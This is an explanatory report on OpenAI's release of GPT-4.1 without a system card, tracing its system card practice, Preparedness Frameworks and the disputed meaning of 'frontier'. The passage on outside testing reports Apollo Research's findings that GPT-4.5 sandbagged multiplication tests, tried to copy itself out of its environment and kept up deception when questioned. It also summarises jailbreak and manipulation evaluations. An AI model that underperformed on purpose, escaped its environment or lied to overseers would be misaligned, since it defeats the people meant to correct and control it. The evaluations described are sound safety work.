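# OpenAI's Release of GPT-4.1 Without a System Card

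## System cards and OpenAI's reporting rules before April 2025

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.1 through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. The company did not publish a system card, the safety report that usually came with its models. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model.

A system card, sometimes called a safety report or model card, is an AI developer's account of how it tested a model for safety, what it found and what safeguards it applied. OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without one implies a rule about which models get them. Before April 2025, the company had a written policy on testing its models for severe risks and, separately, a practice of publishing system cards. Whether the policy required the cards depends on its wording and partly on what counts as a card.

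### What a system card contains

The system card that OpenAI (2025) published for o3-mini on 31 January 2025 is fairly typical. o3-mini is a small, fast reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The card is more than thirty pages long. It briefly describes the training data and which versions of the model the staff tested, and nearly all the rest is test results.

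The first tests cover refusals. OpenAI sends the model requests for hateful content or criminal advice, and a program checks whether the model produced anything that company policy forbids and whether it refused a harmless request that only sounds alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (Python is a programming language). On the standard set of forbidden requests, both o3-mini and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, had perfect scores after rounding. Because a test that every model passes is of little use, OpenAI also wrote a harder set, on which o3-mini scored 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.80.

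The next tests cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around the refusals. One of the four tests, an academic benchmark called StrongReject, counts only the most effective tenth of the known techniques for each prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.37 on it and o3-mini scored 0.73. Shorter passages cover invented facts and bias.

The o3-mini system card also covers a risk specific to the API. Developers who build on the model can attach their own instructions to every message from their users, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could let them bypass the model's guardrails. It therefore trained o3-mini to prioritize system messages over developers' messages, and developers' messages over users'. In one test, a developer's message tells the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the solution, while the user tries to trick it into doing so. o3-mini withheld the solution 94% of the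 time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Developers would want to see results like these when deciding whether to use GPT-4.1, which was intended for them.

Outside red teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful output, saw answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 (OpenAI's larger reasoning model) side by side, without knowing which was which. About 14% of their conversations dealt with bioterrorism and a similar share with hacking. OpenAI counted only the conversations in which at least one answer looked unsafe. In those, raters from a data-labelling company judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o 82% of the time and were evenly split on whether o3-mini or o1 was safer. Members of the public also attacked o3-mini on a jailbreaking site belonging to the firm Gray Swan, and succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 1.9% for o1.

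More than half of the card is about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tests for these under its Preparedness Framework in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers acquiring resources and doing AI research without human help. To see the worst case, its staff test both the release version of the model and a version trained to answer everything. Seven biologists spent a week with the unrestricted o3-mini, and all found it significantly useful, beyond what the internet offers, for answering long questions about making biological threats. Ten specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons held 123 conversations with it and at first rated eight High risk, but reviewers later lowered all eight to Medium or Low. Given twelve attempts at each hacking-competition problem, the release version solved 61% of those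 at high-school level and 21% of those at professional level.

Last, the card gives the ratings that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended based on these results: Medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. These made o3-mini a Medium-risk model overall, the highest rating at which OpenAI's policy allowed a release. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on autonomy.

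System cards are limited as evidence because OpenAI picks the tests and does much of the grading itself. For o3-mini, red teamers tested a near-final version, and OpenAI judged that their findings still applied to the version it launched. But the card discloses this, along with some awkward results that outsiders could not otherwise dispute. On a test of whether the model could reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model had been confused about the format for using its tools, in which case the score is a poor measure of its ability.

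### Which models had a card, and when

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company wrote ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, contains a list of its cards since mid-2023. With the launch dates added, and GPT-4 at the head, the record for its main models and for deep research, a web-research tool, looks like this:

- GPT-4, 14 March 2023: card at launch.
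- GPT-4 with image input, 25 September 2023: card at launch.
- GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023: no card of its own.
- GPT-4o, 13 May 2024: card in August 2024, almost three months late.
- GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024: no card of its own.
- o1-preview, 12 September 2024: card at launch.
- o1, 5 December 2024: card at launch; OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) bears the same date.
- o3-mini, 31 January 2025: card at launch.
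- Deep research, 2 February 2025: card on 25 February, 23 days late.

OpenAI's list has no system card for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. The list is incomplete (it leaves out o3-mini, whose card was only days old), so this is good evidence, but not proof, that neither model had one.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it stated only that the model did not score above Medium in any risk category. The delay in publishing the full system card drew a complaint in a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*. The post compared archived copies of the launch page and found that a short "Risk Scorecard" had appeared by 26 July, giving one overall rating of Medium and no breakdown. It objected that OpenAI had promised a rating for each category and had published nothing on how it tested the model. OpenAI published the full card, with the breakdown, five days after the post. A note added to the post welcomed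 the card but still found it thin on the dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAI published late, but it seems to have done the testing in time. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than 100 outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o, some with access to early versions for several months before release.

OpenAI released deep research in a similar way. Press reports disagree about the month of the launch, but OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), is dated 2 February 2025. At first the tool was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. In its Paris update, the company promised to publish a system card "before we expand access", and it more or less kept that promise. The card appeared on 25 February, the same day that OpenAI began giving the tool to its $20-a-month Plus subscribers, according to Willison's *Deep research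 System Card* (2025). Pro subscribers had by then used it for three weeks with no public account of its risks. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group rated the model Medium in all four categories, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached Medium in cybersecurity.

By early 2025, OpenAI normally published a system card for a major release, usually on the same day but sometimes weeks or months later. Two cheaper versions of existing models apparently had no card at all. In the Paris update, two months before GPT-4.1, OpenAI was already using the word "frontier" to describe the practice, writing that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". It is hard to say what that word excluded, because the same list includes DALL·E 3, which makes images, Sora, which makes video, and Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

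o3-mini is an awkward case too. On a virology troubleshooting test it scored 53% to o1's 59%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair, it scored 39% to o1's 48%, although a special set of internal tools lifted an almost final version to 61%. If a frontier model is one at or beyond the most capable now available, o3-mini qualifies on some measures and fails on others. OpenAI gave it a full card anyway.

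### What the first Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, stayed in force until the company replaced it on 15 April 2025. It therefore applied on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI rated risk in each of four categories on a scale from Low to Critical. It could release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that risk was High or below.

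The framework is broad about which models to test. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". (Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.) The trigger is a change in what the models can do, regardless of how they compare with competitors' models. On the web page announcing the framework, however, OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The framework uses "frontier" several times but doesn't define it.

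OpenAI wrote that it would test base models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's staff build these versions for the test, like the unrestricted o3-mini that the biologists used, to find out how much harm a determined person could do with the model. The passage does not make clear whether a new product needs a fresh round of tests if OpenAI makes it by further training an older, already tested model. The answer depends on the earlier phrase about non-trivial capability change, and somebody has to judge what is trivial.

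Under the framework, a Preparedness team runs the tests and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotates yearly. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends each case to the leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

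The Safety Advisory Group was an advisory body and remained one under *Preparedness Framework v2*, which replaced the earlier framework in April 2025. Leadership can still approve or reject its recommendations. In May 2024, the board added a check by creating a Safety and Security Committee with the power to delay a major release. Everyone in this chain is inside OpenAI or on its board. OpenAI also provided for independent audits of the test results, but the Safety Advisory Group would set the schedule, and leadership or the board could also request an audit.

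The document contains very little about publishing. It mentions system cards once, in a list of safety processes that OpenAI "already" had in place, next to red-teaming and the monitoring of jailbreaks, and no clause requires them. The word "publish" also appears once, where OpenAI compliments other organisations for publishing their own safety policies. A clause headed "Internal visibility" provides that the board and people within OpenAI can see reports and decisions, with redactions where necessary.

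The nearest thing to a duty to inform the public is the Scorecard, a table of risk ratings before and after safeguards that OpenAI said it would maintain and update frequently. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* interprets this as a promise of a public document. That seems the better reading, even though the framework never calls the Scorecard "public", because the Scorecard is one of three sections of a document that OpenAI itself published online, with a sample of the format. But such a promise would not require a system card for GPT-4.1. The Scorecard was meant to show the company's *current* level of risk in each category more than to report on each release, so a new model no riskier than the last would leave it unchanged. A table of ratings also does not contain refusal tests, jailbreak scores or red-teaming results.

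Neither OpenAI's own rules nor American law at the time required it to publish a system card for every model. Publishing them was a custom, and OpenAI described it in terms that left it discretion. In its report to the G7 process, which came out the day after GPT-4.1, the company wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's only promise to publish reports on new models was in the voluntary commitments that it and six other companies made at the White House in July 2023, which are separate from the framework and have their own scope clause.

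## February 2025: a full system card for GPT-4.5, a model called not frontier

Less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with a full system card, though it also described that model as not frontier. In the first version of the card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". It deleted the sentence the same day, 27 February 2025, but kept the card online.

*Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, presented the model as the company's largest and best for chat. OpenAI released it immediately to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and to developers on every paid API tier. Unlike o1 or o3-mini, GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. OpenAI instead put far more computing power into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That made the model expensive to run. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) put its price at 15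 to 30 times that of GPT-4o. OpenAI was unsure from the start whether to keep GPT-4.5 in the API, and in April it named GPT-4.1 as the replacement.

### The deleted sentence

The sentence opened the card's section on Preparedness Framework tests, where OpenAI gave two reasons for it. GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with the company's earlier reasoning models, and it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests. OpenAI also wrote there that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model and was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4. By this usage, a model is frontier if it can do something that OpenAI's earlier releases could not, regardless of its size or what rival companies' models can do.

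Accounts of the deletion differ slightly. According to The Verge's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, warns it's not a frontier AI model*, the card leaked before the announcement and OpenAI later removed the line. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, recalled in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the public saw the card before anything else, and that the version linked from the launch post already lacked the line. Kahn wrote that the card came out alongside the model and that OpenAI cut the line hours later, "for reasons unclear". The writer Alberto Romero reported in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* that OpenAI had also removed the tenfold efficiency claim.

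### The tests for dangerous capabilities

The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 Medium risk overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI also posted these ratings on a web page, *GPT-4.5 system card*. In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called them a step down from the reasoning models because cybersecurity and autonomy had gone from Medium back to Low.

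OpenAI tested GPT-4.5's cybersecurity skills on more than 100 problems from public hacking competitions, giving it twelve attempts at each. It solved 53% of the high-school-level problems, 16% of the college-level problems and 2% of the professional-level problems. The much smaller o3-mini had done better at the high-school and professional levels.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for weapons because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was the company's definition of Medium. OpenAI asked the model long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Without its safeguards, GPT-4.5 scored 59% on magnification (growing the agent in quantity), between 19% and 28% on three other stages, and 0% on formulation. With them, it scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols,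 GPT-4.5 scored 18%, compared with 28% for deep research and 42% for the median PhD scientist.

OpenAI was less sure about nuclear weapons. It believed GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but it had used no classified information in its evaluation and wrote that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy's involvement.

In tests of autonomy, GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 30 percentage points below deep research. It scored 40%, 38 points below deep research, on tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up a copy of another language model on a server.

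GPT-4.5 did better on tests of persuasion. In one, it played a con artist trying to get money out of GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model, largely by asking for only two or three dollars, though deep research collected more in total. In another test, the model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%.

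These results support OpenAI's second reason fairly well for deep research, which beat or roughly matched GPT-4.5 in every comparison OpenAI made outside persuasion. GPT-4.5's results were closer to those of o1 and o3-mini. It tied with both on a machine-learning competition test and on multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and did slightly better than o1 on paid freelance programming tasks.

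The first reason is harder to reconcile with the card. OpenAI described GPT-4.5's results on persuasion as "state-of-the-art", so on its own tests the model was at the frontier in that category. Tricking GPT-4o is weak evidence that a model could manipulate people, though, and OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to measure this risk. In the card's introduction, OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, but it wrote in the conclusion that GPT-4.5 "increases certain risks".

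### Refusals, jailbreaks and outside testers

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o1 on the everyday safety tests. In this selection, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden requests: no unsafe answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Harder forbidden requests: no unsafe answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks written by human red teamers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
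| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Harmless requests with text and an image: model complied | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Maths tutor keeps the solution secret (system message) | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

GPT-4.5 was about as safe as GPT-4o on most of these and much less safe than o1 on several. It also refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests with images. GPT-4.5 does worse in the appendix's breakdown by subject than the averages suggest. On the harder requests, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers about violent crime 78% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. For threatening hate speech, the figures were 82% and 91%.

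OpenAI did save effort on human red teaming. Instead of running a new round for GPT-4.5, it reused difficult prompts from its work on o3-mini and deep research, on the grounds that models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of the o3-mini prompts and 46% of the deep research prompts, slightly better than GPT-4o on both sets and worse than o1.

Two outside organisations also tested the model. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people in charge of it. Apollo told GPT-4.5 to pursue a goal at all costs and put it in six situations where scheming was the best way to achieve it. GPT-4.5 did not scheme in three of them, whereas o1 had schemed in all six. In another, it deliberately did badly on multiplication questions, though less consistently than o1. It tried to copy itself out of its environment in 2% of cases, and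 in those it kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo concluded that GPT-4.5 posed less risk of scheming than o1, although it scored higher than GPT-4o on the scheming tests. Mowshowitz thought the 2% rate was worrying even under such extreme instructions, but no more alarming than what earlier models had done.

METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and saw some of OpenAI's internal results. In quick experiments, the model performed at a level between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. OpenAI also published the caveat that outsiders who test a model only after training can give limited assurances about its safety.

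### How far the precedent goes

In February 2025, OpenAI published a system card reporting GPT-4.5's safety tests at length, even though the card said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI later deleted that statement, but by then it had run the tests and written them up.

OpenAI may have published a card for GPT-4.5 because it was the largest model the company had made, or because it went into ChatGPT as well as the API. The card therefore doesn't show that OpenAI owed one to every model it considered less than frontier. OpenAI also had a reason to test GPT-4.5 whatever it called the model, because the increase in computing power was far past the doubling that triggered new evaluations under the first Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said the model was at the "next order of magnitude" in scaling. Once OpenAI had the test results,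 it had done most of the work of producing a card.

OpenAI appears to have published no card for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, so it could also have had a custom of publishing cards for big new models and skipping cheaper versions of existing ones. The GPT-4.5 card rules out a settled practice of publishing cards only for models that OpenAI called frontier.

### How commentators read the sentence

Most early commentators read the sentence as a remark about the model's quality. Kahn took it as a sign that OpenAI was ambivalent about the model. GPT-4.5 trailed reasoning models in mathematics and coding and seemed to lag Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released that week. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

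Romero guessed that OpenAI had deleted the line for public relations. The company was charging 10 to 25 times more for a model that it called ten times more efficient, and it had just told customers that this model was not at the frontier. The guess is plausible and would explain why OpenAI removed the efficiency claim at the same time, but Romero offered no evidence from inside the company.

Lambert thought the label was wrong and considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model with an unexciting release. He argued that it was the largest model the general public had ever been able to try, and estimated that its training compute was about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's launch post was closer to his view than to the card, describing GPT-4.5 as "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", the kind of learning used in pre-training. The word "frontier" was loose enough for OpenAI to make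 both statements without contradicting itself, because a model can be the furthest advance of one training method and still perform worse than models built another way.

Mowshowitz saw a safety problem in OpenAI's freedom to decide which models count as frontier, and credited the philosopher Toby Ord with spotting it. Some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models, so if the company can decide that its largest model is not one, it can exempt that model from those commitments. Mowshowitz did not think GPT-4.5 itself was dangerous, and accepted OpenAI's finding that it brought no new risks. He wanted OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to treat any future model as frontier automatically if it used more compute than the company's previous ones. That rule would prevent OpenAI from waiting for test results before choosing the label. But a rule based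 on compute alone would miss small models that outperform large ones, as o3-mini had outperformed GPT-4.5 at hacking.

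## April and May 2025: the GPT-4.1 release and OpenAI's reasons for publishing no system card

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller, cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. All three were available to developers through the API but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, said that ChatGPT users were already getting many of the improvements through updates to GPT-4o. It also announced that OpenAI would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key capabilities at a much lower cost. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 but did not publish one for GPT-4.1.

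By the morning of Tuesday, 15 April, OpenAI had still not published a safety report for GPT-4.1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card. The same day, OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework with a second version.

On 16 April, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which it called its most capable yet, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (2025). OpenAI published a full system card for these models, although it released GPT-4.1 without one the same week. In the card, OpenAI reported that METR had spent 15 days testing early versions, and that American and British government institutes had also had early access.

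Some press accounts wrongly place the second framework before GPT-4.1. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, for example, described GPT-4.1 as the first model OpenAI had released since announcing changes to its safety testing. The second framework is dated 15 April, a day after GPT-4.1's release, and OpenAI called o3 and o4-mini the "first launch" under it.

GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, on 14 May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had planned to offer it only through the API but changed its mind because users asked for it. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team plans could choose GPT-4.1 from a menu. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users and became the model that free users fall back on when they reach their GPT-4o limit.

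On the same day, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The company also promised to publish such results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). GPT-4.1 remained in ChatGPT until February 2026 and stayed in the API after that.

### What the launch post reported

Almost all of the long launch post is about performance. OpenAI gave results for more than two dozen tests of academic knowledge, coding, following instructions, handling long texts, interpreting images and using outside software tools. Six companies that tried the model early contributed their own findings. Thomson Reuters, for example, found that its legal assistant was 17% more accurate at reviewing several documents together with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o.

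OpenAI carefully disclosed the limits of its benchmark results. It said it had left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they would not run on its systems, and that counting them as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score from 54.6% to 52.1%. It also warned that the model it used to grade another test often marked answers wrongly, and it published a second set of scores from a better grader.

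The post reports no safety tests. It doesn't cover refusals, jailbreaks, red teaming or dangerous capabilities, and it gives no rating from the Safety Advisory Group. The closest it comes is a check for "overconfidence", in which a developer tells the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the information, and OpenAI counted that as a test of following instructions. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, an assessment from the same week, found that OpenAI had not mentioned any safety concern about the model.

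OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 for building agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as resolving customers' requests. In its post, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 made unnecessary edits to code 2% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The post omitted how easily a user might talk the model out of its instructions, which OpenAI had reported for o3-mini and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI may well have run safety tests without publishing the results. In its release notes for 14 May, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini "went through standard safety evaluations". It did not say when, so the tests could have taken place before or after the April release.

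### The reasons OpenAI gave

Amdo's statement in April implies a rule that OpenAI writes separate system cards for frontier models and not for others. Amdo didn't define "frontier" in the words TechCrunch quoted. The rule also doesn't fit GPT-4.5, which got a full card in February although OpenAI had said it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's other statements that week make the label harder to apply. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), released the same day TechCrunch published Amdo's statement, OpenAI promised to "publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". It listed earlier models for which it had done this, including o3-mini and GPT-4.5. The list may be only a loose record of past publications. But if GPT-4.5 was a frontier release after all, it is hard to see why GPT-4.1, which replaced it in the API, was not.

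OpenAI's marketing also described GPT-4.1 in terms that would suit a frontier model. Neowin's headline was *OpenAI announces GPT-4.1, its "smartest model for complex tasks"*, and R&D World called GPT-4.1 the company's latest flagship.

Amdo's word "separate" is consistent with another defence, that an older card already covered GPT-4.1. OpenAI used this argument for o3-pro in June 2025, when it explained in its release notes that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details. Amdo's quoted statement about GPT-4.1 does not mention any other card.

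In May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation in a series of posts on X. Heidecke called GPT-4.1 a notable improvement but wrote that it "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", as ForkLog quotes the post. (A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or sound.) Heidecke added that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence" and concluded that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

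People outside OpenAI can check these criteria, at least roughly. According to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, GPT-4.1 takes in text and images and produces text. Earlier OpenAI models did the same. The criteria explain why OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4's image input, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator, which all let people use AI in a new way, but not why it published one for GPT-4.5, an ordinary chat model.

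Another reason Heidecke gave was that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed "at parity" with it on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations, according to posts quoted by McKay in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*. Readers need the results to judge that claim, and OpenAI published them on the Hub the same day, a month after developers had started using the model.

Later in April, CyberScoop also asked OpenAI to clarify its policy. CyberScoop reported that a spokesperson pointed to passages in the second Preparedness Framework, mainly the rule on which releases the framework covers. The spokesperson also made a separate argument based on the scope clause in OpenAI's 2023 commitments.

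### GPT-4.1's results and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI's launch post includes results that can be used to test Amdo's claim. In this selection, scores are percentages, and o1 and o3-mini use their "high" reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (paid freelance programming) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
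| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (finding one of two similar passages in a long text) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every test here, often by a wide margin. It scored highest of the five models at repairing software and at finding passages in long texts. But it was 26 points behind o1 and 39 behind o3-mini in competition mathematics, and about 10 points behind both in science.

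GPT-4.1's lead on SWE-bench Verified is less solid than it looks. OpenAI warned in the post that results on this test depend heavily on the prompts and tools used with the model, and its own figures support this. In the January o3-mini system card, o1 was nine points ahead of o3-mini, but in the April post o3-mini is ahead of o1. With OpenAI's internal tools, an almost final version of o3-mini had scored higher than GPT-4.1. The post's summary also misstated GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5 as 26.6 points, when the scores in the post's table give a lead of 16.6.

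Google's and Anthropic's models scored higher than GPT-4.1 at repairing software. ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models* gives scores of 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* puts both at around 63%. The two figures for Claude probably come from different test set-ups, but GPT-4.1 scored lower in both articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on MultiChallenge with 51.9%, according to *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, and R&D World found GPT-4.1 behind Google's and Anthropic's models on GPQA.

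GPT-4.1 did better against other models that answer without first reasoning at length. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes results from the research group Epoch AI, which measured 67% on GPQA Diamond in its own tests, close to OpenAI's figure. On FrontierMath, a set of original expert-level mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 solved 5.5%, the best result for a non-reasoning model, while the reasoning model o3-mini solved 11%.

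Amdo was right if "frontier" refers to overall ability. On 14 April GPT-4.1 trailed rivals' models, as well as two of OpenAI's own older models in mathematics and science. The release of o3 two days later settled the matter. According to OpenAI's summary in the o3 and o4-mini card, METR found that the two models could do more on their own than any other public model.

Whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier is less clear when skills are judged separately. OpenAI's launch post called it "a leading model for coding", which is fair among OpenAI's own models but doubtful across the industry. The company also reported a record score of 72.0% for answering questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Judged skill by skill, GPT-4.1 was at the frontier for long videos, close to it for repairing software, and well short of it in mathematics.

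Another possible meaning is ability at a given price, which would suit a model that OpenAI sold on value. Developers pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and OpenAI calculated that a typical query would cost 26% less than with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 mini cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.1, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave both an overall score of 53, which was higher than Claude 3.7's score and equal to that of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that developers could now do "gpt-4o-quality things 25 × cheaper".

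Willison found that GPT-4.1 nano was OpenAI's cheapest model to date, but that several small models from Google, Amazon and Mistral cost less. Epoch AI pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about the same as nano and scored close to GPT-4.1 mini. It was therefore reasonable to describe GPT-4.1 mini as near the frontier for its price, but less reasonable to say the same of the full GPT-4.1.

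*GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* argues that a faster and cheaper model can in effect create a new risk by making some uses practical or profitable for the first time, but it judges the added risk from GPT-4.1 to be very small.

Defining "frontier" by overall ability favours OpenAI most, but it poorly matches how the company assesses danger. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that its safety commitments would apply when the risk rose in any one category, because abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and still be unusually good at hacking. Readers would need GPT-4.1's scores in each risk category to know whether it was at the frontier in a way that mattered for safety, and the launch post does not include any.

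### What the second Preparedness Framework covers

The second framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion, which it planned to handle through other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. It also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, leaving High and Critical as the only capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI can release it.

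A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. For cybersecurity, it must remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. For self-improvement, it must have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

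The coverage rule that the spokesperson cited to CyberScoop builds on these thresholds. The framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks that go with that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document in which OpenAI sets out how it will prevent a dangerous capability from causing severe harm. OpenAI gives four examples of what the rule covers:

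- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, "e.g., OpenAI o1 or OpenAI o3";
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones that only OpenAI's own staff use;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

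According to a footnote to the last example, models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one it has already judged to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

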